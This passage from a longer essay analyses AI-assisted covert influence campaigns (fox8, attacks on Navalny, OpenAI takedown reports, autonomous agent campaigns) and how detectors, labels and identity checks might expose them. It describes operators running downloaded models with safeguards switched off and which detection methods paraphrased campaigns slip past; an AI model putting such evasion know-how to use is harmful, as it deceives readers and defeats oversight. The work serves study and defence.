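The network's posts mostly promoted cryptocurrency, and software for detecting LLM text could not distinguish them from posts written by people. The accounts mixed original tweets, replies and reposts, and many used selfies stolen from real people. Most accounts were over seven years old, which would have reassured a reader who distrusts new accounts.

A reader who came across a refusal could have recognised it, but refusals were rare. Tweets containing the phrase averaged 1.3 per account, and the fox8 accounts had posted about 150 tweets each. If refusals appeared at that average rate, about one tweet in 110 contained one, and someone who read ten tweets by one account had a 9% chance of seeing one. Few people were reading the accounts anyway. They had an average of 74 followers, about 14 of which were other accounts in the network.

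A refusal also exposed a network that attacked the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. In autumn 2023, an account called Nikki, with a photograph of a young woman, replied to one of his posts that it could not fulfil the request because of OpenAI's policy on harassment. *Hey, fellow humans!*, a report for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (Thomas, 2023), started from that reply and identified at least 64 accounts on X that apparently belonged together. They posed as supporters of Ukraine, many as ordinary Americans, and accused Navalny and his colleagues of secretly serving the Kremlin.

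This case is unusually informative because the operators changed their method partway through. In the summer, the accounts pasted identical or nearly identical messages. From 26 September, the operators seem to have used ChatGPT to write every post, and the copying largely stopped. The new posts were grammatical, relevant and good at insinuation. They were also oddly melodramatic, with hashtags nobody else used and many metaphors about food. Accounts that claimed to be in a particular state forced in references to its weather or to local food such as gumbo.

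Thomas thought that most of the posts would pass as genuine individually. Several of them under one tweet seemed uncannily alike, though probably not enough for most users to be sure they were fake. As a researcher who already knew what the accounts were, Thomas may have overestimated what other people would notice.

The timing became more regular after the switch. On a typical day from Monday to Thursday, 56 accounts were active, compared with 45 on Fridays and seven to nine at weekends. Activity peaked at 7am Greenwich Mean Time, or 2am in Texas, where some of the accounts were supposedly based. The network was inactive from 4pm to 11pm Texas time. A reader who opened a supposed Texan's profile and worked out the hours might have become suspicious, but the text of the posts gave readers little reason to open it.

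### What an AI company can see

Many later cases come from OpenAI, which, unlike readers and platforms, can see the requests that operators type into its models. One 2025 case, which it called Sneer Review, included a TikTok video about the closure of the US aid agency USAID. OpenAI published a screenshot and reported that the network had generated the channel's name, the subtitles and every visible comment. Anyone who read those comments to learn what other viewers thought would have been reading text from a single operator.

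That thread did contain a clue in the accounts' names and languages. An account with a Korean name commented in Urdu, and accounts with Thai and Hebrew names commented in English. Each combination is possible for a real person, but together they look strange. According to KPBS (2025), the operation also generated comments criticizing a game, then an article claiming the game had met widespread backlash.

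In October 2026 OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two more campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian. The Russian operators ran a "Social Research Center" in Latin America that aimed mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. According to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026), they hired local researchers who apparently did not know whom they worked for and who wrote much of what the centre published. A reader looking for AI text would therefore have found much that people had written in good faith.

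The operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to a superior, but also for forged leaks and audio scripts. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) recounts a claim in those reports that the operators had impersonated an education office in Lima and told schools to hold events mentioning Stepan Bandera, a controversial Ukrainian nationalist. Matching stories appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press, but OpenAI warns that the operators also took credit for events they had nothing to do with.

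The Iranian campaign is more relevant to comment threads because its operators produced comments in bulk as well as articles. They invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles under those names in about a dozen outlets. i24NEWS's *Iran-based network used AI and fake journalists to place articles* (2026) reports that the comments portrayed the United States as aggressive and Iran as a victim, and that some promoted the operators' articles. Dozens of batches consisted of hostile replies to Iran International, a broadcaster critical of the Iranian government.

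The articles reached people because publications with existing audiences printed them, including one with nearly two million Facebook followers. The comments attracted few likes, views or replies. On the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 (least impact) to 6, OpenAI put the articles in category 4 and the comments in category 2. It had earlier defined category 2 as activity on several platforms with no evidence that real people picked it up or shared it widely. The same operators used the same company's models for both, so poor writing probably doesn't explain the difference.

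Using a chatbot can even make a campaign easier to catch. Security Affairs' *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation* describes a case from August 2026 in which OpenAI traced some AI-written social media posts to a much larger Russian operation. The operation's website contained copied academic work and text that OpenAI's models had not written. If the operators had written the promotional posts themselves, OpenAI would not have had this lead.

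### Campaigns reported from outside

On 27 August 2026, X announced that it had found about 200,000 inauthentic Chinese accounts. Headlines connected them with opposition to AI data centres in the United States, as in *X claims it found a Chinese bot farm* (Moon, 2026). But only about 200 of the accounts, or one in a thousand, had posted on AI and energy policy. X did not say what the others were doing, according to *X Uncovers 200,000 Chinese Bot Accounts as State-Linked Influence Networks Persist* (Zhang, 2026).

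Networks of that size existed before ChatGPT. Zhang notes that Twitter reported about 200,000 spam accounts around a Chinese operation in 2019 and roughly 150,000 around another in 2020, so the number of accounts is weak evidence of whether AI was involved. TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* adds that the 200 accounts amplified views that real US citizens already held. Exposing the accounts doesn't show that those citizens' objections were insincere.

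In September *The New York Times* covered a more automated kind of campaign. *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, 2026) reports that operators in Iran, China and Israel released hundreds of AI agents, which opened fake accounts on several platforms and posted about politics with little human involvement. The results were crude, but the agents ran on Chinese models that anyone can download, in most cases with the safeguards switched off. Such a model is less likely to refuse a request, and an operator who runs it privately sends no requests to an AI company, so the two mistakes that exposed the earlier campaigns would be unlikely.

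*Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams* (Grimme, 2026) mixed GPT-written messages into real streams of posts and tested several detectors on them. Combining the detectors' results by user, topic and period revealed clear patterns from the planted campaigns. Applied to posts about the 2024 US presidential election, the method found growing amounts of AI-generated content and coordinated activity.

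A cluster of AI-written posts on one topic is weaker evidence of coordination than it looks, particularly in a year when many people were taking up chatbots. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 5% of human-written posts. If people wrote all 200 posts on a new topic themselves, it should flag about 10, and it would rarely flag 20 by chance. If it flags 20, AI text is probably more common there than usual. But if one honest poster in ten used a chatbot, and the detector caught half of those posts, it would flag about 19 without any campaign.

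### How far outsiders can check

The cases differ a good deal in what anyone else can verify.

| Case | Operator | Basis for the claim | What outsiders can examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| fox8 network | Not identified | Shared links and dense mutual following | A public data set of the accounts |
| Replies to Navalny | Not identified | Working hours and choice of target | Posts that X has not removed |
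| Russian research centre | A group in Russia | Requests to ChatGPT, mostly in Russian | The centre's publications and the press stories |
| Iranian journalists | Unnamed people in Iran, possibly for hire | Requests to ChatGPT, mostly in Persian | The articles and bylines |
| Data-centre posts | China | X's own investigation | Mainly X's description |
| AI agents | Iran, China and Israeli groups | Unnamed US officials and security researchers | Very little |
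| 2024 election posts | Not identified | Combined detector scores | The published method |

Even careful inferences about who runs a campaign can be fragile. Thomas found no conclusive evidence of who attacked Navalny, but observed that the posting hours matched a working day in Moscow and fitted Kyiv, an hour behind, less neatly. Ukraine keeps summer time until late October, however, so Kyiv and Moscow shared the same time for most of the six weeks in question, and the hours are hardly better evidence for Russia than for Ukraine. Motive doesn't settle the question either, because the Kremlin would gain from dividing its opponents, but many supporters of Ukraine also dislike Navalny's movement.

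OpenAI bases its attributions on better evidence, including the operators' requests, but nobody outside the company can read those requests. After an Iranian case in 2024, bne IntelliNews reported in *OpenAI claims it banned "Iranian influence operations" using its tech* that it had found no active X accounts with the posts OpenAI had described. X had probably suspended the accounts, but the reporters were left with nothing to examine.

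The fake journalists left more evidence. Middle East Monitor, a London-based outlet, had published at least 21 articles under four of the invented names, and it removed the articles identified as AI-generated. Langmoen looked into one persona separately in *How Iranian Operatives Used AI To Publish Fake Stories In US Media*. Such checks can confirm that a writer doesn't exist, but they seldom reveal who invented the writer. That generally takes company records or legal powers, as it did for the 2017 net neutrality comments.

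### The campaigns nobody caught

All of these cases are known because something gave them away, and that giveaway also determines which accounts end up in the data. Yang and Menczer's search for ChatGPT's phrase returned 9,112 accounts. They compared the 1,140 accounts in the fox8 network with 7,972 accounts outside it that had posted the phrase. The two groups add up to the search total, so every fox8 account in the study had posted the phrase at least once. If the operators had other accounts that never posted it, the study doesn't include them.

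The same problem applies to whole campaigns. OpenAI has exposed 30 covert influence operations in two and a half years, but those cases don't show how many others it missed. If it exposed half of the operations that used its models, it missed 30, but if it exposed only a tenth, it missed 270.

Ecologists have a method for this sort of problem. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and see how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. If two investigators independently find *n*₁ and *n*₂ campaigns, and *m* of these are the same, the total is roughly

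*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ ÷ *m*.

If one investigator found 30 campaigns and the other found 20, with 6 in common, the estimated total would be 100. Together they would have found 44 and missed 56.

Investigators share leads, which makes the overlap larger than chance would. OpenAI acknowledged that its 2024 investigation of an Iranian campaign had benefited from information Microsoft published the week before. If sharing raised the overlap from 6 to 12, the estimate would drop to 50 even though the true number was still 100. The method also misses campaigns that neither investigator could find, such as those run privately on downloaded models.

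Low engagement in the known campaigns is weak evidence about undetected ones. Suppose that 80 of 100 campaigns are careless and attract few readers, while 20 are careful and attract many. If investigators mostly catch the careless ones, the known cases will show low engagement even though the careful campaigns reach many readers.

| Type of campaign | Number | Chance of exposure | Exposed | Missed |
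|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless, small audience | 80 | 50% | 40 | 40 |
| Careful, large audience | 20 | 5% | 1 | 19 |
| Total | 100 | | 41 | 59 |

Of the 41 exposed campaigns, 40 would have a small audience. Anyone who generalised from these 41 would conclude that campaigns almost never find readers, even though a fifth of all campaigns do.

The bias could also run the other way, because journalists and investigators are more likely to notice a campaign with many readers. If the two chances of exposure were reversed, 10 of the 14 exposed campaigns would have a large audience, and the known cases would make campaigns look far more successful than they are. Both effects probably operate, and nobody has measured which is stronger. In GZERO Media's *Generative influence*, Georgetown University researcher Josh Goldstein warned in 2024 that people "should not over-index" on OpenAI's report of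 ineffective operations.

Cases that come to light without a mistake by the operator are better evidence. The Zurich experiment on ChangeMyView is one such case, because the researchers revealed it themselves. It shows that covert AI accounts can last for months on a busy forum, though one case isn't enough to estimate how often this happens.

Exposure doesn't always end a campaign. OpenAI's *STORM-2035* (2025) reports that the Iranian operation OpenAI had banned in August 2024 came back and generated batches of short comments in English and Spanish. Accounts on X posing as residents of the target countries then posted the comments.

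### How much does better text matter?

Few dispute that LLMs let campaigns produce more and better text. DiResta (2026) agrees in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, citing examples such as Iranian propagandists who used Anthropic's Claude to draft doctrine for their influence campaigns. But she considers it an open question whether such campaigns influence public opinion.

Schroeder and colleagues expect AI to make a large difference, partly by removing the limits that human labour put on operations such as Russia's in 2016. AI agents could find the communities most open to a message and win followers there. They could also test millions of small variations and keep whatever works. So the argument that AI will manufacture an apparent consensus assumes that AI will both improve the prose and help operators find an audience.

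Sceptics such as Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argue that reach and demand limit influence more than the quality of the text does, because most people never see a given piece of propaganda and those who seek it out tend to agree with it already. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026) grants that current models are very persuasive in conversation but argues that turning this into real influence may be harder.

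Simple arithmetic supports the sceptics, at least where a campaign starts with few readers. If a campaign reaches 1% of voters and moves each of them by 2 points, average opinion moves by 0.02 points. Doubling the text's persuasiveness would raise this to 0.04 points, while reaching ten times as many people with the original text would raise it to 0.2. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether AI can increase reach.

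The known cases mostly suggest that AI-written text hasn't greatly increased the reach of fake accounts. The fox8 accounts had few followers and the Iranian comments few views, and OpenAI reports that operations placing material in real media tend to reach further than those relying on fake accounts. This evidence is limited because it comes only from campaigns that were caught, and undetected ones may have reached more people. The comparison between the Iranian campaign's articles and its comments suffers less from this problem, because OpenAI caught both together.

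A campaign can also find an audience without much help from AI. Patrick Warren and Darren Linvill of Clemson University studied 11 invented stories about the extravagance of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, including one that his wife spent a million dollars at Cartier. They explain in an interview, *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026), that a Russian campaign had influencers push the stories into communities inclined to believe them. The researchers measured each story's spread by counting posts on X that contained a pair of words almost nobody had used together before, such as "Zelenskyy" and "Cartier". On average, a story accounted for 8% of all posts about Zelenskyy in the week after its release.

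That is a large share of attention, but posts mocking or debunking a story contain the same words as posts by people who believe it. The researchers also chose well-documented stories, which are likely to be ones that spread. Linvill thinks the campaign aimed to change what people talk about more than what they think. If so, studies that measure only changes of opinion would miss much of its effect.

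AI can change minds in conversation. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), models were more persuasive than champion debaters and professional canvassers. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) puts the advantage at about 5 points across nearly 20,000 conversations and asks why nothing similar has appeared outside such studies. He concludes that the ability doesn't carry over to the real world. His question is fair, but successful covert persuasion might go unnoticed, so the lack of known successes can't settle whether he is right.

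*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) describes a field experiment that randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Another used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

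| | Change on the attitude scale | Equivalent on a yes-or-no question |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert persuasion | 0.034 standard deviations | 1 percentage point |
| One open conversation | 0.36 standard deviations | 21 percentage points |

The open conversation had about eleven times the effect on the attitude scale. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force anyone to sit through an argument. This supports the sceptics' point about reach, since the covert chatbot could argue its case only when the subject came up.

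But comment threads differ from chatbot conversations. The story about Mill Road has already raised the subject, so everyone who reads the thread below it sees the hired man's case. His comments are much shorter than a chatbot conversation, though, and don't respond to the reader's particular beliefs. They also appear to come from three neighbours, while even a persuasive chatbot is only one voice.

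## Evidence from many accounts, and how it can reach readers

Nobody reading the Mill Road thread has enough information to connect tomh_88, Graham W and Sal D. Someone with a year of comments from the newspaper's whole site might be able to. If those three names kept appearing under the same parking stories and hardly anywhere else, the accounts would probably be connected. Researchers and platforms search for campaigns in much the same way, using software to compare thousands of accounts.

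### Linking accounts that have too much in common

*Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (Pacheco, Hui and colleagues, 2020) describes a method that works with almost any kind of shared behaviour. An analyst first guesses what independent people would rarely do, such as link to the same dozen obscure pages. Software then records which accounts did it and connects every two accounts that share any of it, giving more weight to pairs that share more. The analyst deletes the weaker connections, looks for groups of accounts that are still connected, and reads their posts.

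The weights have to allow for popularity, because thousands of strangers may link to the same news story. A common solution is to give each item a weight of

ln(number of accounts ÷ number of accounts that shared the item).

Suppose 1,000 accounts discuss Mill Road. If 500 of them link to the council's announcement, the announcement gets a weight of ln 2, or 0.69. If only 5 link to a blog post about parking, the post gets a weight of ln 200, or 5.3. The similarity score for two accounts multiplies their weights for each item they share, so sharing the blog post adds 28, about 58 times the 0.48 added by sharing the announcement.

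In one of the case studies, Pacheco and colleagues reasoned that an operator might have a language model paraphrase posts but would probably keep the same hashtags to reach the same audience. They searched tweets from around the 2018 US midterm elections for accounts that used an identical sequence of hashtags on the same day, and found 1,809. On one day the largest group had 404 accounts, all posting through an app called Backfire Trump, which tweeted at the president about deaths from gun violence. These accounts were connected, but people who sign up for a protest app are not necessarily hiding anything.

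Another case study looked for accounts that passed usernames among themselves. Six accounts shared seven names, including @ProTrumpMvmt and @AntiTrumpMvmt, and some repeatedly switched sides while appearing to raise money for both. Anyone who visited one of these profiles on a given day would have seen an ordinary partisan.

One weakness of the method is how it separates strong links from weak ones. In three of the five case studies, Pacheco and colleagues kept the strongest 0.5% or 1% of links. That rule always leaves some accounts connected, even in a discussion with no campaign. They suggest that a better test would be to shuffle the data many times and see how often chance alone produces a link as strong as the real one. They also checked groups by hand to estimate precision, but nobody can calculate recall without a full list of a campaign's members.

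### A test on campaigns with known members

Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026), in *TeleTwin*, solved the problem of missing lists by creating the campaigns themselves. They collected 1.07 million messages from March to August 2025 from 195 public Telegram channels (feeds that one publisher sends to subscribers). The channels covered the conflicts between Israel and Gaza and between Israel and Iran. The researchers then added LLM-written campaigns about invented organisations or vague rumours to a copy of the data. They never posted these campaigns.

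Each detector scored every channel by how much it had in common with others. Simple counts of matching posts were misleading because large news channels covering the same events inevitably publish many similar posts. Antonakaki and Ioannidis therefore divided the number of matches between two channels by the square root of the product of their post counts. Two news channels with 1,000 posts each and 50 matches score 0.05, while two small channels with 100 posts each and 20 matches score 0.2.

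The table gives the results as AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| What the detector compares | Campaigns that suit it | Harder campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | 1.00 when channels copied one another | 0.36–0.53 when each post had its own wording |
| Timing | 0.95–0.97 when channels posted together | 0.42–0.54 when they did not |
| Shared words | 0.86–0.93 for most reworded campaigns | 0.63 for the smallest campaign |
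| Meaning | 1.00 for every high-volume campaign | 0.94 and 0.87 for the two quietest |

Comparing meaning worked even when half of a campaign's channels wrote in Russian and half in English, because the software gives a sentence and its translation similar scores. It also caught small campaigns and campaigns that ran during the busiest weeks of the war. So AI rewording alone doesn't hide a campaign from an analyst who has all the posts.

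An analyst would have struggled to find the two quietest campaigns, even though their AUCs make them look easy. With an AUC of 0.87, about 13% of ordinary channels, or some 25 of the 195, outrank a typical campaign channel, and analysts usually start at the top of the list. For one of the quiet campaigns, the ten most suspicious channels from each of three versions of the test included only one correct channel out of thirty, or 3%. Picking ten channels at random would have done slightly better, at 5%, since the campaign had ten of the roughly 205 channels. For the other quiet campaign, an average of 10% of the ten most suspicious channels were correct.

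An analyst could lower the threshold until the detector caught 80% of the campaign's channels. For the quiet campaign that was harder to detect, this also flagged 16.6% of ordinary channels, or about 32 ordinary channels for 8 campaign channels.

The rate of false alarms varied by political community. The detector flagged 30% of channels offering alternative views on geopolitics, 29% of those that compile public footage and reports about the war, and 27% of those aligned with Iran. It flagged 16% of pro-Russian channels, 2% of Palestinian and Arab ones, and none of the Israeli ones. A different method can have a different bias. During the war between Israel and Iran, the detector based on shared words flagged five of the eight Israeli channels, or 62.5%. With so few channels, the exact percentages mean little, but Antonakaki and Ioannidis give a convincing explanation. Channels that relay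 the same news agencies or official sources naturally resemble one another, and such channels are more common in some political communities than in others.

They also built a simulation in which an LLM played 100 ordinary channels, and every detector failed there. Comparing meaning had found one type of campaign perfectly in the real data, but its AUC on that type was about 0.6 in the simulation. The simulated ordinary channels were about 40 times as similar to one another as the real ones, so the campaign no longer stood out. Campaigns may become harder to find for the same reason if many real users start writing with AI. The simulation probably exaggerates the problem, because one model wrote everything, while real people use different chatbots and have their own opinions. The simulated campaign channels also published more unrelated posts, which made them harder to find.

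Some simulated channels repeated the campaign's claims after seeing them, and the detector then flagged several of these channels as members of the campaign. A detector could likewise flag real people whom a campaign had persuaded.

### Showing readers what the software finds

Readers can't run these comparisons, but a platform could show them the results. Schroeder and colleagues propose optional "AI shields", which would label posts that probably belong to an AI-run campaign, explain the label briefly, and let users hide the posts or move them down the feed.

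The Telegram results suggest that readers could mostly trust such labels against a high-volume campaign, where a detector set to catch 80% of the campaign's channels would label eight of ten and at most one ordinary channel. Against the quiet campaign that was hardest to detect, four out of five labels would be wrong, and many of the wrongly labelled channels would share a political outlook. The explanation given with a label might matter more than the label itself, because readers can check a claim that nine other accounts posted the same sentence but can't do much with a claim that a post resembles others in meaning.

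Schroeder and colleagues also suggest pooling anonymous feedback from people who use the shields, but warn that a campaign could corrupt that feedback by reporting its opponents. Platforms have little commercial reason to look hard for fake accounts, because they inflate the engagement figures that bring in revenue.

For that reason, Schroeder and colleagues want independent bodies to examine the evidence too. Their proposed AI Influence Observatory would be a network of academic groups, charities and international institutions that agree on standards of evidence, share data in forms that protect privacy, and publish verified reports. Such reports would help with cases like the 200,000 Chinese accounts that X announced in August 2026, where outsiders had little evidence beyond X's own description. However, investigations take time, so most people will have read a thread long before any report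 about it appears. The observatory would also depend on platforms for data. Governments could force platforms to cooperate, but Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that badly designed rules could become a political weapon. The uneven false alarms on Telegram suggest one way this could happen, since a government could choose a detector that mostly flags its critics.

### Training readers

Readers might also learn to get better at spotting fake accounts on their own. In the "Spot the Troll" quiz, from Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub, people judge whether each of eight social media profiles is genuine. After each answer, they see an explanation of the clues, such as extreme language, an attractive young face in the profile picture, or a lack of personal details. More than a million people have used the quiz, according to Clemson's *Media Forensics Hub launches updated “Spot the Troll”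 quiz*.

In *The Spot the Troll Quiz game increases accuracy*, Lees, Banas and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 2,847 Americans to take the quiz or play a simple video game. Everyone then judged eight new Twitter accounts, half belonging to real people and half to "trolls" from Russian, Iranian or Venezuelan campaigns. Quiz takers got an average of 4.25 right, compared with 3.82 for the others.

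The average hides two opposite changes, which the table shows separately. The second row is calculated from the study's "discernment" score (trolls caught minus real accounts wrongly called trolls).

| | After the video game | After the quiz |
|---|---|---|
| Trolls called trolls | 49% | 66% |
| Real accounts called trolls | 38% | 49% |
| Real accounts recognised as real | 46% | 40% |
| Likelihood ratio of a "troll" verdict | 1.31 | 1.34 |

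The last two percentages in each column add up to less than 100, presumably because some people were unsure. After the quiz, people caught more trolls but also accused more real users, so their accusations were about as likely to be right as before. In a discussion with 100 trolls and 900 real people, someone as accurate as the quiz-takers would catch about 16 more trolls than someone who hadn't taken the quiz, and wrongly accuse about 100 more real people.

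The gap between the first two rows widened from about 12 to 17 percentage points, a small but statistically significant improvement, so people weren't simply saying "troll" more often. The improvement came mainly from Republicans and independents, who had done worse than Democrats without the quiz. The quiz also made people less confident in their ability to spot fake accounts, as its designers intended. Overconfident readers might benefit from that even if their judgement improved only a little.

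Some of the researchers work at the centre that made the quiz, but they registered their main hypotheses in advance and reported the unfavourable results. A bigger limitation is that people took the test straight after the quiz, and the test used accounts from before ChatGPT. The clues the quiz teaches are also habits of past operators. Graham W's comment about his mother isn't extreme, and it contains the kind of personal detail that trolls are supposed to lack.

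Warnings about a particular campaign can fail if they don't rebut its arguments, and their benefit can fade quickly. Zerback, Töpfl and Knöpfle (2020), in *The disconcerting potential of online disinformation*, showed 2,353 people pro-Russian astroturfing comments and tested three kinds of advance warning. The comments changed people's opinions and made them less certain, even after a warning. Only a warning that rebutted the comments' arguments helped, and only for a short time. The related study of what readers believe the public thinks had the same result.

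Whoever writes such a warning has to predict what the campaign will say, which is harder when an LLM can keep producing new arguments. Sometimes the comments are true, so there is nothing to rebut. The council would then have to tell Mill Road's readers that one man is posting under three names, but it doesn't know whether he is.

### Pooling what readers notice

Groups of readers can share evidence as well as opinions. On r/RealOrAI, a Reddit forum, people post pictures and videos, and others argue about whether AI made them. In some posts the poster already knows the answer, and a bot reveals it after 12 hours. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May — For Now* (Elmas, 2026) compared the community's overall view with the answer for 285 such posts.

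The community judged 72% of the 285 items correctly. Calling every item real would have been right 58% of the time, because 166 were real. The community recognised 95 of the 119 AI items but also judged 55 real ones to be AI, which gives a likelihood ratio of 2.4. If one item in ten were AI-made, a community verdict of "AI" would raise the probability that an item was AI-made from 10% to 21%. That is more useful than a "troll" verdict from someone who has taken the quiz, though judging a picture and judging an account are different tasks. People who set a challenge probably choose confusing material, so the community might do better on ordinary pictures.

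A forum has an advantage over a simple vote because one person's discovery can settle the question for everybody. Only 3.9% of the individual comments that gave reasons mentioned tracing the item to its source, for example with a reverse image search, compared with 20.6% of the bot's summaries of whole discussions. The two percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the summaries came mostly from posts where nobody knew the answer, and the forum's rules discourage people from revealing a known one. Still, it makes sense that a link to the original photograph would count for more than many comments about odd-looking hands.

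The community also became more suspicious over the year. The odds that it would mistake a real item for AI rose by about 16% a month. Its overall accuracy didn't change significantly, probably because it also got better at catching AI items, but a community that labels more items as AI will also accuse more honest people.

Pooling observations might help readers spot a campaign if one of them finds evidence the others can check, such as the same comment under another name on a different site. AI-written campaigns leave fewer such copies. Without evidence they can check, readers can only combine their impressions, and in the five-day DartPost experiment, combined reports were a weak guide to which active accounts were bots. The people running a campaign can also join the discussion and vote for their own accounts.

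### Facts about accounts

Platforms already hold information that could contradict a persona, and they can publish some of it without deciding who is fake. In November 2025 X began showing the country or region where an account is based and how often it has changed its username. Both facts would have helped in earlier cases. For example, the accounts that attacked Alexei Navalny in 2023 posed as Americans but posted during eastern European working hours. Few readers would have worked out those hours, but they might have seen the mismatch straight away from a country label.

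In an invented example, 1,000 accounts in a discussion of American politics all claim to be in the United States, but 100 of them belong to a campaign run from abroad. If the labels place 60 of the campaign's accounts abroad, along with 18 real Americans, a reader who sees a foreign label can be 77% sure that the account belongs to the campaign. A contradiction between the label and the persona is much better evidence than a foreign label alone, because most people who post from other countries don't pretend to be anywhere else.

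Country labels can be wrong about honest users. People travel, and many protect their privacy with virtual private networks, which send their internet traffic through another country. These networks can also make a foreign account look local. The labels don't expose domestic campaigns, and may even make them look more genuine, because someone hired to post from within the country is correctly labelled as local. Readers also have to open the profile to find these details, and Rossi and colleagues doubted that most would bother.

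Username changes are harder to interpret because many people change theirs for ordinary reasons. Pacheco and colleagues found groups of accounts that used the same name in turn, which is more suspicious, but a count of name changes on one profile can't show whether other accounts have used the same names.

### Labels on AI text

Lawmakers and platforms have paid more attention to labels that disclose the use of AI. These labels affect how readers judge a text but seem to have less effect on their views on its subject. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports an experiment in which a representative sample of British adults read a news article, labelled as AI-generated for half of them. The label made the article seem less accurate but didn't change support for policy. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos,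 Shani and colleagues, 2026) found in an experiment with 1,601 Americans that labelled messages were as persuasive as unlabelled ones.

That isn't necessarily irrational, because an argument can be sound whoever or whatever wrote it. Labels might matter more in a comment thread, where readers also want to know how many people hold a view. But they would help only if they appeared on the campaign's posts. *AI disclosure labels may do more harm than good* (2026), a press release about a study of science posts, also warns that labels may amplify misinformation.

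Labels also affect how people judge the unlabelled content around them. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, showed 877 German Instagram users twelve posts with pictures, six of them AI-generated or AI-altered. For some participants, three of those six carried a label. Participants rated how sure they were that the event in each picture had happened, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. A label lowered the rating of an AI picture by 0.091, and seeing labels raised the ratings of unlabelled pictures by 0.019.

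These two figures show how many AI pictures a platform would have to label for belief in them to fall overall. If it labels a share *c* of them, the average rating of AI pictures changes by

−0.091*c* + 0.019(1 − *c*).

The result is zero when *c* is about 17%. Above that, labels reduce belief in AI pictures on average. If a platform labelled half of them, the average rating would fall by 0.036. But an operator who avoids labels has a *c* of zero and can only gain.

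However, the gain may be tiny. When Pawelczyk and colleagues analysed the two kinds of unlabelled picture separately, the increase was statistically significant only for genuine photographs, where it is welcome. For AI pictures it was 0.011, which could easily be due to chance. The experiment used pictures, so the effect on comments could be larger or smaller.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that supply text generators to mark the output in a form that software can recognise, except where the tool only helps with standard editing. Anyone who uses AI professionally to publish text that informs the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI generated it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. As adopted in 2024, the Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed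 giving generators already on the market more time to add the marks. Pawelczyk and colleagues put the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of global annual revenue.

If Mill Road were in the EU, the disclosure duty would not affect anyone on the thread. Lena Ortiz used a chatbot for a personal comment, and the Act exempts personal, non-professional use. The hired man is paid, but he types his own comments. A company that filled the thread with AI comments might have to disclose that, though an operator already hiding behind false names is unlikely to comply. The machine-readable marks could help even without the operator's cooperation, but only if they survive being copied into a comment box and the newspaper's site checks for them.

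China's rules go further. Since September 2025, they have required all AI-generated content, including text, to have a visible label and a hidden one in the file's metadata. They also penalize removing the labels. If everyone complied, even sincere comments written with AI would carry a label.

### Proof that an account belongs to a person

A platform could instead check that each account belongs to a different person, which is known as proof of personhood. An organisation would confirm that an applicant is a real person who hasn't applied before, then issue a digital credential, and the platform would allow one account per credential. In the Mill Road thread, the hired man could then use only one of his three names, so readers would see two people against the closure instead of four, and two in favour as before.

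Schroeder and colleagues consider stronger identity checks among the most promising ways to make mass manipulation harder, but they also raise serious objections. Millions of people online have no official identification. Face and fingerprint checks create privacy risks, and thieves can hijack verified accounts. Real-name rules could also endanger dissidents and whistleblowers, who need anonymity to speak safely.

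They propose letting people post under any name once they have passed the check. Cryptography can let someone prove that they hold a valid credential without revealing whose it is. The newspaper would know that Graham W was a person with no other account on its site, but not who he was. Schroeder and colleagues would also make people repeat the check periodically, to limit the damage from hijacked accounts. Hiding identities protects users from the newspaper and from one another, but an organisation still has to carry out the original check. A dissident would have to trust it to keep its records from the government, and people without documents would need another way to prove who they are.

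A small subscription fee would be simpler. At a dollar a month per account, the 1,140-account fox8 network would have cost its operators $1,140 a month, compared with about $300 once to verify that many American accounts by text message. That might deter a cryptocurrency spammer but not a government. Paying by card would also reveal the user's identity to the payment company, which brings back part of the privacy problem.

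Charging a fee or requiring a credential doesn't stop someone from hiring real people. The owner of the car park could pay three residents of Mill Road to object as if no one had asked them to, and all three would pass the check.
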